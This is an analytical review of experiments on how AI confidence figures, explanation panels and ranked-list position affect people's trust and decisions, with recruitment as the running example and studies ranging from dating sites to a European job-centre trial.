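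Without a confidence figure, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the figure, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80 per cent, even if they had to accept the answer without seeing it. This is the pattern expected of calibrated trust, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the same cases tended to be hard for both the AI and the people. When the AI's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own answers were no improvement because they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. Telling people that they had a fact the AI lacked, marital status, made no difference, but the AI was almost as accurate without it, so the fact gave them little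 advantage.

A low confidence figure gives the recruiter a reason to look further, but this helps only if there is more information to find. If the figure for Costa is low because the CV is short, the recruiter will also be unsure after reading it. She may judge Costa better than the system can if she also reads the cover letter, which the system doesn't use.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a chart of contributing factors computed with SHAP. People's willingness to switch no longer varied with the AI's confidence, and their accuracy didn't improve. They could have told when the model was unsure by adding up the bars, because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in those cases. The researchers suspect that people instead checked whether the top factors were sensible. Marital status was often the top factor, and it seemed equally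 sensible whether the model was sure or unsure. Only nine people took part, too few to rule out a useful effect, though the result is consistent with the small pooled effect of explanations in larger experiments.

Confidence figures don't always change behaviour this much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. The effect of confidence depended on the quality of the explanation beside it.

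### A figure ten points too high

Zhang's participants could rely on the figure because the researchers had checked it. Li, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the figure is wrong in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They asked 126 people to say which of three American cities appeared in a photograph. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group.

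After ten practice photographs without feedback, people said whether the AI's confidence figures were too low, about right or too high. Only 29 per cent of those with the underconfident AI and 26 per cent of those with the overconfident one were correct, slightly fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Most people assumed that the figures were right.

The researchers ran a second experiment with another 126 people. This time they told people before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers as they practised. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI could now describe the problem. Both groups then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

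| Average confidence | Support | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Gain in accuracy from AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | None | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (right) | None | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | None | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Warning and feedback | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (right) | Statement and feedback | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
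| 80% (too high) | Warning and feedback | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and people gained hardly any more from the advice than before. They had come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were as accurate as ever. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. People gained much more from correct confidence figures than from a warning about wrong ones, but this comparison is between two experiments and was not randomised.

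More feedback can work better. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in an animation. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence figures meant. After every trial, they found out whether the AI had been right. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten to 87 per cent in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62 to 88 per cent with an underconfident one. When the researchers reversed the figures, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern.

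Those figures were unusually informative, since someone who read them perfectly would have been right 97 per cent of the time. The recruiter also gets far fewer than 50 prompt corrections, and she almost never learns how the people she rejected would have done.

The confidence figures that are best for making a decision may not be the best for learning to judge. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94 per cent accurate, and then worked without it. Those who practised with the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, but those who saw correctly calibrated probabilities did not, probably because most of these were close to 0 or 100 per cent and did not discourage extreme answers. All the groups improved about equally at telling cancerous cells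 from non-cancerous ones.

### Loans and job candidates in Cagliari

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two experiments at the University of Cagliari, in which 146 people approved or rejected loans and 96 screened job candidates. The loan experiment was the one in which counterfactual explanations had done well. Everyone in the reanalysis saw an AI's answer, a confidence figure and either a local explanation, which listed contributing factors, or a "model-centric" one, which gave rules or a summary of how the model worked.

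When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds that people were right by 2.83, and local explanations multiplied them by 1.46. The paper's coefficients imply that, with low confidence, people were right in about 49 per cent of these cases when given a model-centric explanation and 59 per cent when given a local one. With high confidence, the figures were about 73 and 81 per cent respectively.

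The AI was right in every one of these cases, so a panel that merely persuaded people to agree with it would have produced the same increase. Every answer in the reanalysis came with an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The effect of the confidence figures is also hard to isolate, because the high and low figures belonged to different applicants. Those with high figures may have been easier for people to judge too, as in Zhang's experiment.

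The researchers produced the loan figure by rescaling a measure of the model's uncertainty to run from 0 to 100, so it was not a probability. They counted anything below 44.3 as low confidence. On a yes-or-no question, a model that picks the likelier answer must give that answer at least a 50 per cent chance. Someone who read "40%" as the chance that the AI was right would conclude that the opposite answer was more likely to be correct.

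Cau and Spano studied over-reliance in cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. They divided people by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low and increased it among people who scored high. The researchers suggest that high scorers may engage with the reasons and convince themselves that a wrong answer is right.

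This finding rests on only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). The effect sizes are also unclear. For people with a low need for cognition, the text reports a fall in over-reliance from 28 to 11 per cent, while the coefficients imply a fall from about 81 to 62 per cent in the hiring task. Both show a fall, but the evidence is too weak to justify a vendor designing different panels for different personalities. The analysis of over-reliance also leaves out cases where the AI was confident but wrong, which is when a recruiter most needs protection.

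### OkCupid's false match percentages

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had shown some users false match percentages. The real percentage came from questions about values and preferences. *OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) describes the calculation. Each user says what answers they want from a partner and how much each question matters, from 0 points for irrelevant to 250 for mandatory. The site works out what share of the available points each person earns from the other, multiplies the two shares and takes the square root. If one person earns 90 per cent of the available points and the other earns 40 per cent, they are a 60 per cent match. The site then lowers the figure if the pair have answered few of the same questions. The final percentage summarises how well each person's answers fit the other's wishes and is not the probability of any outcome.

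*We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), by one of OkCupid's founders, is the company's own account of testing whether its match percentage predicted successful matches or created them. OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30 per cent that it was 90. According to Malysz, the chance of a first message rose from 14.2 to 16.9 per cent, and the chance that a message led to a conversation of at least four messages rose from about 10 to 17 per cent. The company also told pairs with a true match of 90 per cent that it was 30, and Refinery29 (2014) gives their chance of a conversation as 16 per cent. Pairs did best when they were a good match and were told so.

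The false figure thus made a conversation between poorly matched people about as likely as one between well-matched people who thought they were a bad match. It had this effect even though users could, as the sociologist Wade (2014) points out, look at the photographs, read the profile and compare answers. Trusting the percentage was reasonable, since the site had taught them to and it normally reflected their answers. The recruiter is in the same position, with a number she has reason to trust and a CV she could read more closely.

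Rudder published no sample sizes, so readers can't tell how precise these percentages are. Exchanging four messages also doesn't show that a relationship would succeed, and some users may just have been giving a fair chance to someone they were told was a good match.

The experiment also shows a problem with checking match scores against user behaviour. Rudder writes that the match percentage correlates with message success and conversation length. Some of that correlation must come from the display, because people try harder with someone they believe is a 90 per cent match. A vendor that tests its scores against which candidates recruiters contact will have the same problem. Recruiters contact Adams partly because the screen shows 92, and the vendor then counts that contact as evidence that the score was right.

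### "Adams is a strong fit"

The wording of the panel's explanation also conveys confidence, and a language model may have chosen it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four ways of getting a confidence level from 23 openly available models answering multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated an answer when asked ten times, then by hedging words such as "probably". Percentages that the models wrote out were the worst calibrated. They clustered on multiples of five, and some were below 25 per cent for the model's preferred answer out of four, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25 per cent.

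*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited five models and found that their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. At least one was a small model that got only 16 per cent of answers right, and Terranova's models were small to medium-sized, so the best current models may do better. Still, a vendor who asks a language model to add "confidence: 90%" to a panel should not rely on the number until someone has checked it.

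Words avoid false precision, but readers interpret them differently. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers what probability a hedged answer conveyed, they typically gave a range 23 points wide. Japanese speakers read confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that GPT-4o was wrong in 15 per cent of the answers it worded with near-certainty, and a small Llama model in 49 per cent. They also note that people rely even more on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. "Adams meets the formal requirements" may therefore be more persuasive than "Adams almost certainly meets the formal requirements".

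In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the wording and length of explanations. They asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's internal probabilities achieved 75 to 78 per cent, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

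Explanations that began with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and those that began with "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A vendor who expands a one-line reason into a paragraph may therefore make recruiters more confident without improving their judgement.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their data to simulate a system that chose its opening words according to the model's internal probability. In the simulation, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Recruitment software could do the same only if it based its wording on a calibrated measure of the ranking's uncertainty.

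## Experiments on ranked lists and matches

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on choosing from a list, as the recruiter must, than on single answers. Most experiments on lists and matches measured whether people liked or accepted a recommendation, not whether they chose well.

### Five matches with real and random reasons

The experiment in *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) came closest to the recruiter's task. Ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives each had to choose the best of five matches. The job seekers picked a vacancy for an invented person, and the other two groups picked a candidate for a vacancy.

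The software scored matches using a network of links between people, skills, industries and jobs, and gave each chain of links an attention weight. The panel showed the three chains with the most weight as a paragraph of text, a bar chart and a diagram in which thicker lines meant more weight. Each person did the task twice with the same five matches, once with the real weights and once with random ones, in random order. Only the stated importance of the facts in the panel changed, so a candidate's accounting experience could go from the main reason to a minor one.

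The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 3 using records from Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site. The records show how far each real pairing got: no contact, a look at the other side's page, an introduction or a match.

| Average over 30 people | Real weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| Time to decide | 330 seconds | 366 seconds |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.43 | 7.12 |
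| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 7.02 | 6.65 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 6.36 |

In all three groups, people rated the real reasons slightly higher on every scale but made slightly worse choices with them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Only seven of the 30 people changed their choice between rounds, so those seven account for the whole gap in correctness. The averages amount to 40 points with random weights and 31 with real ones, and judging by each group's total, as few as four people could have produced that difference.

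Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose work experience was similar to the advertised job. Experience had the highest weight in the real panel and a below-average weight in the random one. Participants talked aloud as they worked, and those who saw the random panel still described experience as the model's main argument. They took facts about the candidates from the panel, weighed those facts themselves, and attributed their own reasoning to the model.

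The real weights influenced some people. One participant chose a candidate because the lines in the diagram were thicker, but that candidate was wrong according to the records. The random panels were less likely to influence anyone because their weights were nearly equal, while a chain in a real panel could have a weight above 0.9.

Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that panels should support people's own decisions instead of persuading them, and that some "healthy friction" between the panel and the reader is useful. In this experiment, the panels that caused more friction were associated with slightly worse choices, at least when judged by Zhaopin's records, although friction might well make a recruiter reconsider a hasty choice.

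### How much the experiment could detect

With ten people in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up. The statistical test also treated the two rounds as if different people had taken part, so it lost the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. And because the list was the same both times, many participants had already made up their minds by the second round and only looked for a reason to change them. Comparing only the first rounds would avoid this problem. When the researchers compared speed this way, they found no significant difference.

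The two panels were also very similar. Recruiters and job seekers mostly read the text, where a large change in weight might appear only as "somewhat important" instead of "very important", and many didn't notice the difference. No one saw the list without panels, so the experiment tested whether the weighting of facts in a panel matters, not whether showing the facts helps.

The real panels were not necessarily faithful either. Attention weights are never negative, so a thick line could represent a fact that counted against the match. Some participants assumed that the five matches were the system's top five and that every reason was in favour. A panel that showed whether each factor counted for or against the match might have worked better.

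The standard for a correct choice is also questionable. A suitable pairing scores 0 if the two sides never came across each other on Zhaopin. Schellingerhout (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, later pointed out that the "right" answers in this field are often recruiters' judgements, so a participant who disagreed with them may have made the better choice. He also thinks role play may have biased decisions, since it is harder to choose a job for an invented person than for oneself. Average scores of little more than 1 out of 3 could mean that people chose badly or that the records are a poor guide to suitability.

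Most of these weaknesses would make a real benefit harder to detect, so the experiment is not strong evidence that panels are useless. They affect the finding about work experience less, because it doesn't depend on who the right candidate was. That finding shows that people can read and use a panel but still miss the information that makes it faithful.

Schellingerhout and colleagues had also expected people to want explanations of why one match ranked above another (contrastive explanations), but found no sign that they did. Participants compared the options themselves, and some already felt overwhelmed. However, the five matches appeared in random order, which gave people little reason to ask why one was above another. Asking people what they want also can't show whether contrastive explanations would improve their choices.

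### "It's nice to have things to talk about"

The same three researchers had interviewed six people, two from each group, for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023). Both recruiters preferred written explanations, partly because they could use the text to persuade other people. One wanted a long version to have more to discuss with the candidate and the company. The researchers note that recruiters could use some paragraphs almost word for word. The recruiters found the diagram less useful, but thought it might help them justify a decision to a supervisor.

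These uses call for plausible reasons more than faithful ones, but the recruiters also cared about accuracy. Both said they would never trust the model blindly and would want to check the CV and the vacancy themselves. They also wanted deal-breakers such as commuting time at the top, so that they could rule people out quickly. A recruiter may therefore use the same panel both to check a match and to sell it to a client.

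Others expected to check less. One job seeker said that if she had any doubts about a match, the explanation would remove them. A company representative said he would trust a model that performed well and use the diagram as a quick check that its reasons were sensible. The model behind these examples ranked matches poorly, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, and the researchers had picked explanations that looked sensible. Six interviews are too few to show how common such attitudes are, but they illustrate how a sensible-looking reason could reassure someone about a weak ranking.

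### Judging a camera before and after the reviews

Researchers who study film and shopping recommendations have long distinguished persuading people from helping them. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims for explanations: transparency, trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction, efficiency (faster decisions), scrutability (letting users correct the system) and effectiveness (better decisions). They warn that these aims can conflict, so a panel that does well on one may do badly on another.

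Early work mostly measured persuasion. In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. Mentioning a favourite actor was especially persuasive, though people's responses varied widely. An explanation could do well in such a test by persuading people to choose films they would not enjoy.

Bilgic and Mooney proposed a better test in 2005, using books. A person rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. The smaller the gap, the better the explanation:

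$$\text{error} = |r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}|$$

Here $r_{\text{before}}$ is the rating based on the explanation and $r_{\text{after}}$ is the rating based on experience. If the first rating is higher, the explanation oversold the item. Bilgic and Mooney found that a bar chart of other people's ratings tended to oversell items when most of those ratings were favourable.

Tintarev and Masthoff used the same test to find out whether explanations should be tailored to the reader. In their camera experiment, one group saw a camera's type, brand and price, another saw the three features they had said they cared about most, and a third saw a bar chart of customer ratings. Everyone rated the camera, read its Amazon reviews as a substitute for using it, and then rated it again.

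| Explanation | Average error | Could not give a first rating | Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three features for everyone | 1.14 | 17% | 2.38 |
| Reader's own three features | 1.88 | 2% | 3.27 |
| Bar chart of customer ratings | 1.77 | 24% | 2.83 |

People preferred the tailored explanations but judged the cameras less accurately with them. Two experiments with films had similar results, with average errors of 1.40 with tailored explanations against 1.14 without them in one, and 1.33 against 0.96 in the other. Hardly anyone declined to give an opinion, so tailoring evidently made people feel able to form one, but their opinions were often wrong.

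Part of the difference may come from missing ratings, since the group that saw the standard features lacks ratings from about one in six people, and those may have been the hardest to get right. The reviews that stood in for experience also leaned positive, as 88 per cent of the customer ratings behind them were good. In a fourth experiment, people watched short films instead of reading reviews. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from all four studies that tailoring made explanations less effective. One result from the film experiment did favour explanations. When people saw only a film's title, 36 per cent could not say how much they would like it, but this fell to 16 per cent after they read a short explanation.

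Readers were harder to persuade than the earlier work suggested. People who saw the bar chart didn't overrate the cameras. Several distrusted charts that were based on only a few customers or had no bad ratings, and took the explanation more seriously when it included some dissent. A "Why this match?" panel that lists only strengths might meet the same suspicion, although a busy recruiter has less time to question it than someone judging four cameras.

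### Reasons for a date

Job matching, like dating but unlike shopping, requires both sides to agree. In *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments*, Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018) tested explanations on a simulated dating site and then on a real one.

The researchers first had to decide how to choose the reasons. In their example, Bob has viewed 25 profiles and sent ten messages, six to women who never smoke and four to women who are slim. The site's algorithm counts messages, so a faithful explanation of why it recommends a slim non-smoker is that she never smokes. But Bob wrote to only a third of the 18 non-smokers he viewed, and to all four of the slim women he viewed. A method based on correlation would therefore give "slim" as the reason.

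In a test with 59 people, those who saw the correlation-based reasons were more satisfied than the other group (3.57 against 3.14 out of 5) and found the explanations more useful (3.77 against 3.00). They also said they understood better why the site had recommended these people (3.97 against 3.41), although the other group had seen reasons closer to those the algorithm used. The two groups' ratings of the recommended people did not differ significantly.

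The correlation-based reasons arguably described Bob's taste better than the algorithm did, and he may have recognised them as an explanation for that reason. But a panel could score highly for transparency in this way while hiding a flaw in the algorithm, which in this case fails to separate what Bob likes from what he happens to see. Kleinerman and colleagues used the correlation-based method from then on. They cite earlier research for the guideline that naming specific features is highly effective "even if these features are not the actual reason" for the recommendation.

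They then tested explanations that also gave reasons the other person might be interested. On the simulated site, participants lost 3 points for each rejection and gained 3 to 4 for each positive reply. Those shown both sides' reasons messaged an average of 3.49 of the five people recommended to them, compared with 2.83 for those shown only the reasons they themselves might be interested. When there was no penalty for rejection, the longer explanations did worse on most ratings.

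The points system could have shown whether people chose better. Writing to someone raises a person's score on average only if the chance of a positive reply is above about 43 to 50 per cent, depending on the size of the gain. But the published results give the number of messages people sent, not the points they earned, so it is unclear whether the extra messages were worth sending.

On Doovdevan, an Israeli dating app, 161 users received one recommendation a day for five days. Those who saw only reasons why they might like the other person wrote to 36 per cent of the people whose profiles they opened. Those who were also told that the other person was likely to be interested wrote to 53 per cent. The app gave no reasons for this claim, to protect privacy, so the increase came from the claim alone. The effect was clear for women (38 per cent against 24) and for people who rarely sent messages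 (47 against 25), but not significant for men.

Fear of rejection may have been keeping those users from messaging people who would have welcomed it. If so, the assurance helped them, but Kleinerman and colleagues did not measure replies on the app, so their results can't show whether this happened. OkCupid's false match percentages had also led people to send more messages, so messages can increase even when the match is poor.

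### Explanations that only restate the answer

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations in a system recommending healthy choices raised trust as much as real ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes this and several similar studies, whose results vary. In one, people agreed with an AI much more often when given placebo explanations than when given none. In another, people shown meaningful highlights on an image differed in confidence from people shown meaningless ones.

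Shymanski and colleagues ran their own test on a task with known answers. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming their state pension to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. One group also read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. A second group read a placebo explanation, which only restated that the given age was the best. The third group read no explanation. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

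In the test, people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for those given no explanation. The useful explanations were significantly better than the placebo. Compared with no explanation, they significantly raised people's accuracy-based bonuses but did not significantly reduce the average error. Yet the placebo and useful groups were equally satisfied with the AI.

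This experiment tested what people had learned, and no one had a panel during the test. It still suggests that a good reason can give people a rule to apply to the next case. "Long payroll experience makes Adams a strong fit" is close to a placebo for a recruiter who wrote "five years of payroll work" in the advertisement. She would learn something new from a panel showing that two of Adams's jobs overlapped.

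### What 46 thumbs-up can show

Newer studies still rely heavily on ratings. *From latent factors to language* (2025) compared explanations based on a recommender's own calculations with explanations based only on what the user had watched. All the significant differences in people's ratings were small or negligible. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. Some researchers now want explanations to persuade. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses language models to write explanations that steer people towards sustainable options.

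The panel with the highest approval comes from *Visible Reasoning*, by Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026). It ranks the sources behind an AI's recommendation by how much each seems to have influenced it. Fifty people tried it on career, investment and travel advice, and 46 gave it a thumbs-up, including all 25 professionals with experience of building AI systems. The four who disapproved were students who found the detailed scores hard to interpret.

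The panel was somewhat connected to what the AI used. In all three scenarios, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. But Anbalagan and colleagues calculate a source's influence mainly from how closely its wording resembles the answer and the AI's reasoning, and they acknowledge that a source can resemble an answer without having caused it.

The thumbs-up is much weaker evidence. Everyone saw the panel, so we can't know how many would have approved of a placebo or of the recommendation alone. The researchers also asked only one question, whether the ranked evidence had helped people "understand and trust" the recommendation. In the career scenario, the AI advised a mathematics graduate to become a policy analyst, mainly because of his social media activity. When users excluded that source, the advice changed to data scientist. Someone who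 discovered this might have understood the original advice much better and trusted it much less. That would be a success for the panel, but the person could not have reported it in a single answer covering both understanding and trust.

Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, asked 120 people to rate explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, presented in short scenarios. People who knew more about how algorithms work gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, though many doubted that the platforms were telling them everything.

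The participants' doubts were reasonable, given the audits of Facebook and TikTok. But their satisfaction is weak evidence that any explanation was true, because they were reading an invented scenario and, unlike the TikTok auditors, had no account history to compare with the stated reason.

Ratings contain some information. People are unlikely to use a panel well if they find it confusing, and the four students' complaints would be useful to a designer. Participants in the pension experiment who did better in the test also rated the explanations as more powerful, though this partly reflects how well they felt they had done. Shymanski and colleagues add that experts' ratings may be more reliable than beginners', which would be a reason to ask recruiters about hiring panels. But people in these experiments have rated placebos as highly as useful explanations, less faithful reasons as more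 transparent, and less accurate descriptions as more satisfying. A vendor's panel with 92 per cent approval could therefore improve decisions, make them worse or have no effect.

### The pull of the top position

A recruiter may choose Adams without reading any reasons, just because Adams is first. In a 2005 experiment with Google results, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two links, and people still clicked the top one more often. People usually read a list from the top and may stop once they find something good enough. They may also assume that the software put the best item first. Telling recruiters that a list is in random order would remove that assumption, but not the habit of reading from the top and stopping early.

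On an ordinary ranked list, the effect of a candidate's position is hard to separate from the effect of the panel, because both favour the same candidate. The top candidate usually has the highest match score and the most pluses, and a language model tends to write more warmly about a strong match. JobMatchAI's paragraphs about weaker matches, for instance, focused on what didn't fit. A panel also can't affect a recruiter who never reads far enough down the list to see it.

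Most of the experiments in this section avoid the effect of position by not using lists. Tintarev and Masthoff's participants rated each item separately, and Doovdevan sent one recommendation a day. Schellingerhout and colleagues used a list but randomised its order, so that position could not consistently favour the model's choice. Randomising makes their comparison of panels fairer, but it also removes the effect of rank, one of the strongest influences on a real recruiter.

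To separate the two effects, a company can vary both. Suppose it takes Brandt and Costa, who are one point apart, and swaps their places for a random half of its recruiters. Within each half, it shows panels to a random half and hides them from the rest. Each candidate keeps the same reasons in either place. The company also hides the match scores, since an 88 listed below an 87 would give the swap away. These invented results show how many recruiters prefer Brandt to Costa:

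| | Brandt listed first | Costa listed first | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panels | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Panels | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The panels raise Brandt's share by 15 points on average and cut the effect of position by two-thirds, because recruiters who have reasons to compare depend less on the order. If the company had kept the usual order, it would have seen the share rise only from 70 to 75 per cent and concluded that panels hardly matter. The panels might instead have strengthened the effect of position if, for example, recruiters had read only the first one.

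The table can't show whether Brandt is the better candidate. If Costa is better, the panels have made recruiters rely less on the ranked order but choose the weaker candidate more often.

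## Evidence from workplaces

Most people in the experiments so far were new to the task and had little to lose by getting it wrong. A recruiter at work has habits, a deadline and a manager, and her choice affects somebody's income. She might check a panel more carefully because the stakes are real, or less carefully because she has forty CVs left to read. Workplace studies can show what professionals do under these conditions, but the researchers seldom know which choice was right.

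A European public employment service is a partial exception. Its counsellors used risk ratings with explanations on real cases, and researchers later checked what happened to the people rated.

### Six job centres and six factors

The service is in an EU country that the researchers do not name. People must register at a job centre to receive unemployment benefit, and a counsellor then rates their risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, six job centres tried a model that produced the same kind of rating from 95 inputs, 89 about the person and six about the job centre.

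The researchers randomly assigned three of the centres, with 77 counsellors, to show only the model's rating and the probability behind it. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six contributing factors computed with SHAP. Counsellors in both groups could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and they scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed for a year.

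For a high rating, the panel listed the six factors that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered the risk most, and for a medium rating, three of each. A counsellor who doubted a high rating would therefore find nothing in the panel to support her doubt.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiment in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*. They found that the factors slightly raised counsellors' confidence and had a negligible average effect on the quality of their decisions. Two later papers on the same experiment looked for gains and losses that the average could hide.

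### Familiar and unfamiliar reasons

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) tested whether counsellors became more confident when the panel matched what they already believed. Nobody had asked the counsellors about their beliefs, so the researchers inferred them from the seven facts that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. For each case, they counted how many of SHAP's six factors were among those seven. They did the same for the group without panels, using the factors the panel would have shown.

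The researchers' regression implies these average levels of confidence:

| SHAP's six factors | Counsellors without panels | Counsellors with panels |
|---|---|---|
| Include none of the seven facts | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Include four or more of them | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Counsellors were more confident after seeing a panel of familiar reasons than a panel of unfamiliar ones, which Wan and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. Most of the gap comes from the unfamiliar panels, which lowered confidence by a quarter of a point compared with having no panel, while familiar panels made almost no difference. The gap also shrank from 0.28 to 0.08 when the researchers widened the comparison to include panels with one familiar factor, and to 0.03 when they included those with two.

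Losing confidence in a rating with strange reasons may be sensible, or it may mean distrusting a model because it detected something new. This paper can't show which, because it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. It is also uncertain how well the seven facts represent counsellors' own beliefs, because counsellors made their final ratings after seeing the model's, so the list partly reflects the model.

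The researchers give an example that applies to hiring. Two candidates have the same predicted performance, but the panel attributes one prediction to a PhD and the other to an online certificate. A manager who already believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and hire them. The explanation would then have led the manager to choose between equally rated candidates on the basis of an untested belief.

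### When the panel lists a college degree

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied the opposite situation, in which the panel contradicts the counsellor. Using data from the centres without panels, they compared the facts associated with the model's ratings to those that led counsellors to change the ratings. They found one clear conflict, over college graduates. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to adjust that risk downwards.

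The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. Counsellors with panels were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them when college education was not among the six factors. When college education was among the six, counsellors with panels were about 14 points less accurate than counsellors who handled similar cases without seeing that factor.

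A second regression separates the ratings that counsellors kept from the ones they overrode. Its coefficients imply these differences between counsellors with and without panels:

| Decision on a high-risk rating | College education among the factors? | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | −2 points | −0.01 |
| Kept | Yes | −7 points | +0.17 |
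| Overrode | No | +2 points | +0.10 |
| Overrode | Yes | −19 points | −0.06 |

Accuracy fell most among overrides of ratings where the panel listed a degree. Wan and colleagues argue that the panel drew the counsellor's attention to the disputed fact and away from others that mattered. When a degree is listed as a risk, a counsellor who is sure that graduates find work easily decides that the model has made a silly mistake and pays less attention to the person's age or long absence from work.

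This would be a different kind of failure from the over-reliance that most laboratory experiments measured. The panel was faithful in that it named a factor that had moved the model's score, but counsellors then made worse decisions about whether to follow the model. They may also have misread the panel. "College education: raises risk" describes how the model reached this rating, given the other data it had about the person, but a reader can easily take it as a claim that degrees cause unemployment.

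The researchers accept that a conflict could improve decisions elsewhere, if staff have information that the model lacks. But they point out that an organisation can't tell in advance which kind of conflict it has. The counsellors couldn't find out either, because the service didn't tell them whether their ratings had proved right.

The two papers do not report how often each group overrode the model, so panels could have led to more overrides, worse ones, or both. The distinction matters because even counsellors who saw no factors were less accurate when they overrode a high rating, by 43 points in ordinary cases and about 16 points in cases where the panel would have listed a degree. The comparison of overrides is also less reliable than the overall comparison, because panels may have changed which ratings counsellors chose to override.

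### Three centres against three

For technical reasons, the researchers could not randomise individual counsellors, so they randomly chose three of the six centres to get panels. Any other difference between the two groups of centres could look like an effect of the panels.

There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. If the panels had no effect, the most extreme split in a given direction would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time, and a test that allowed for differences in either direction could not give a p-value below 10 per cent. The 2022 paper reports much stronger significance because its test reshuffled individual cases, as if the researchers had assigned panels case by case. The 2024 paper also analyses thousands of separate cases and mentions no adjustment for the small number of centres.

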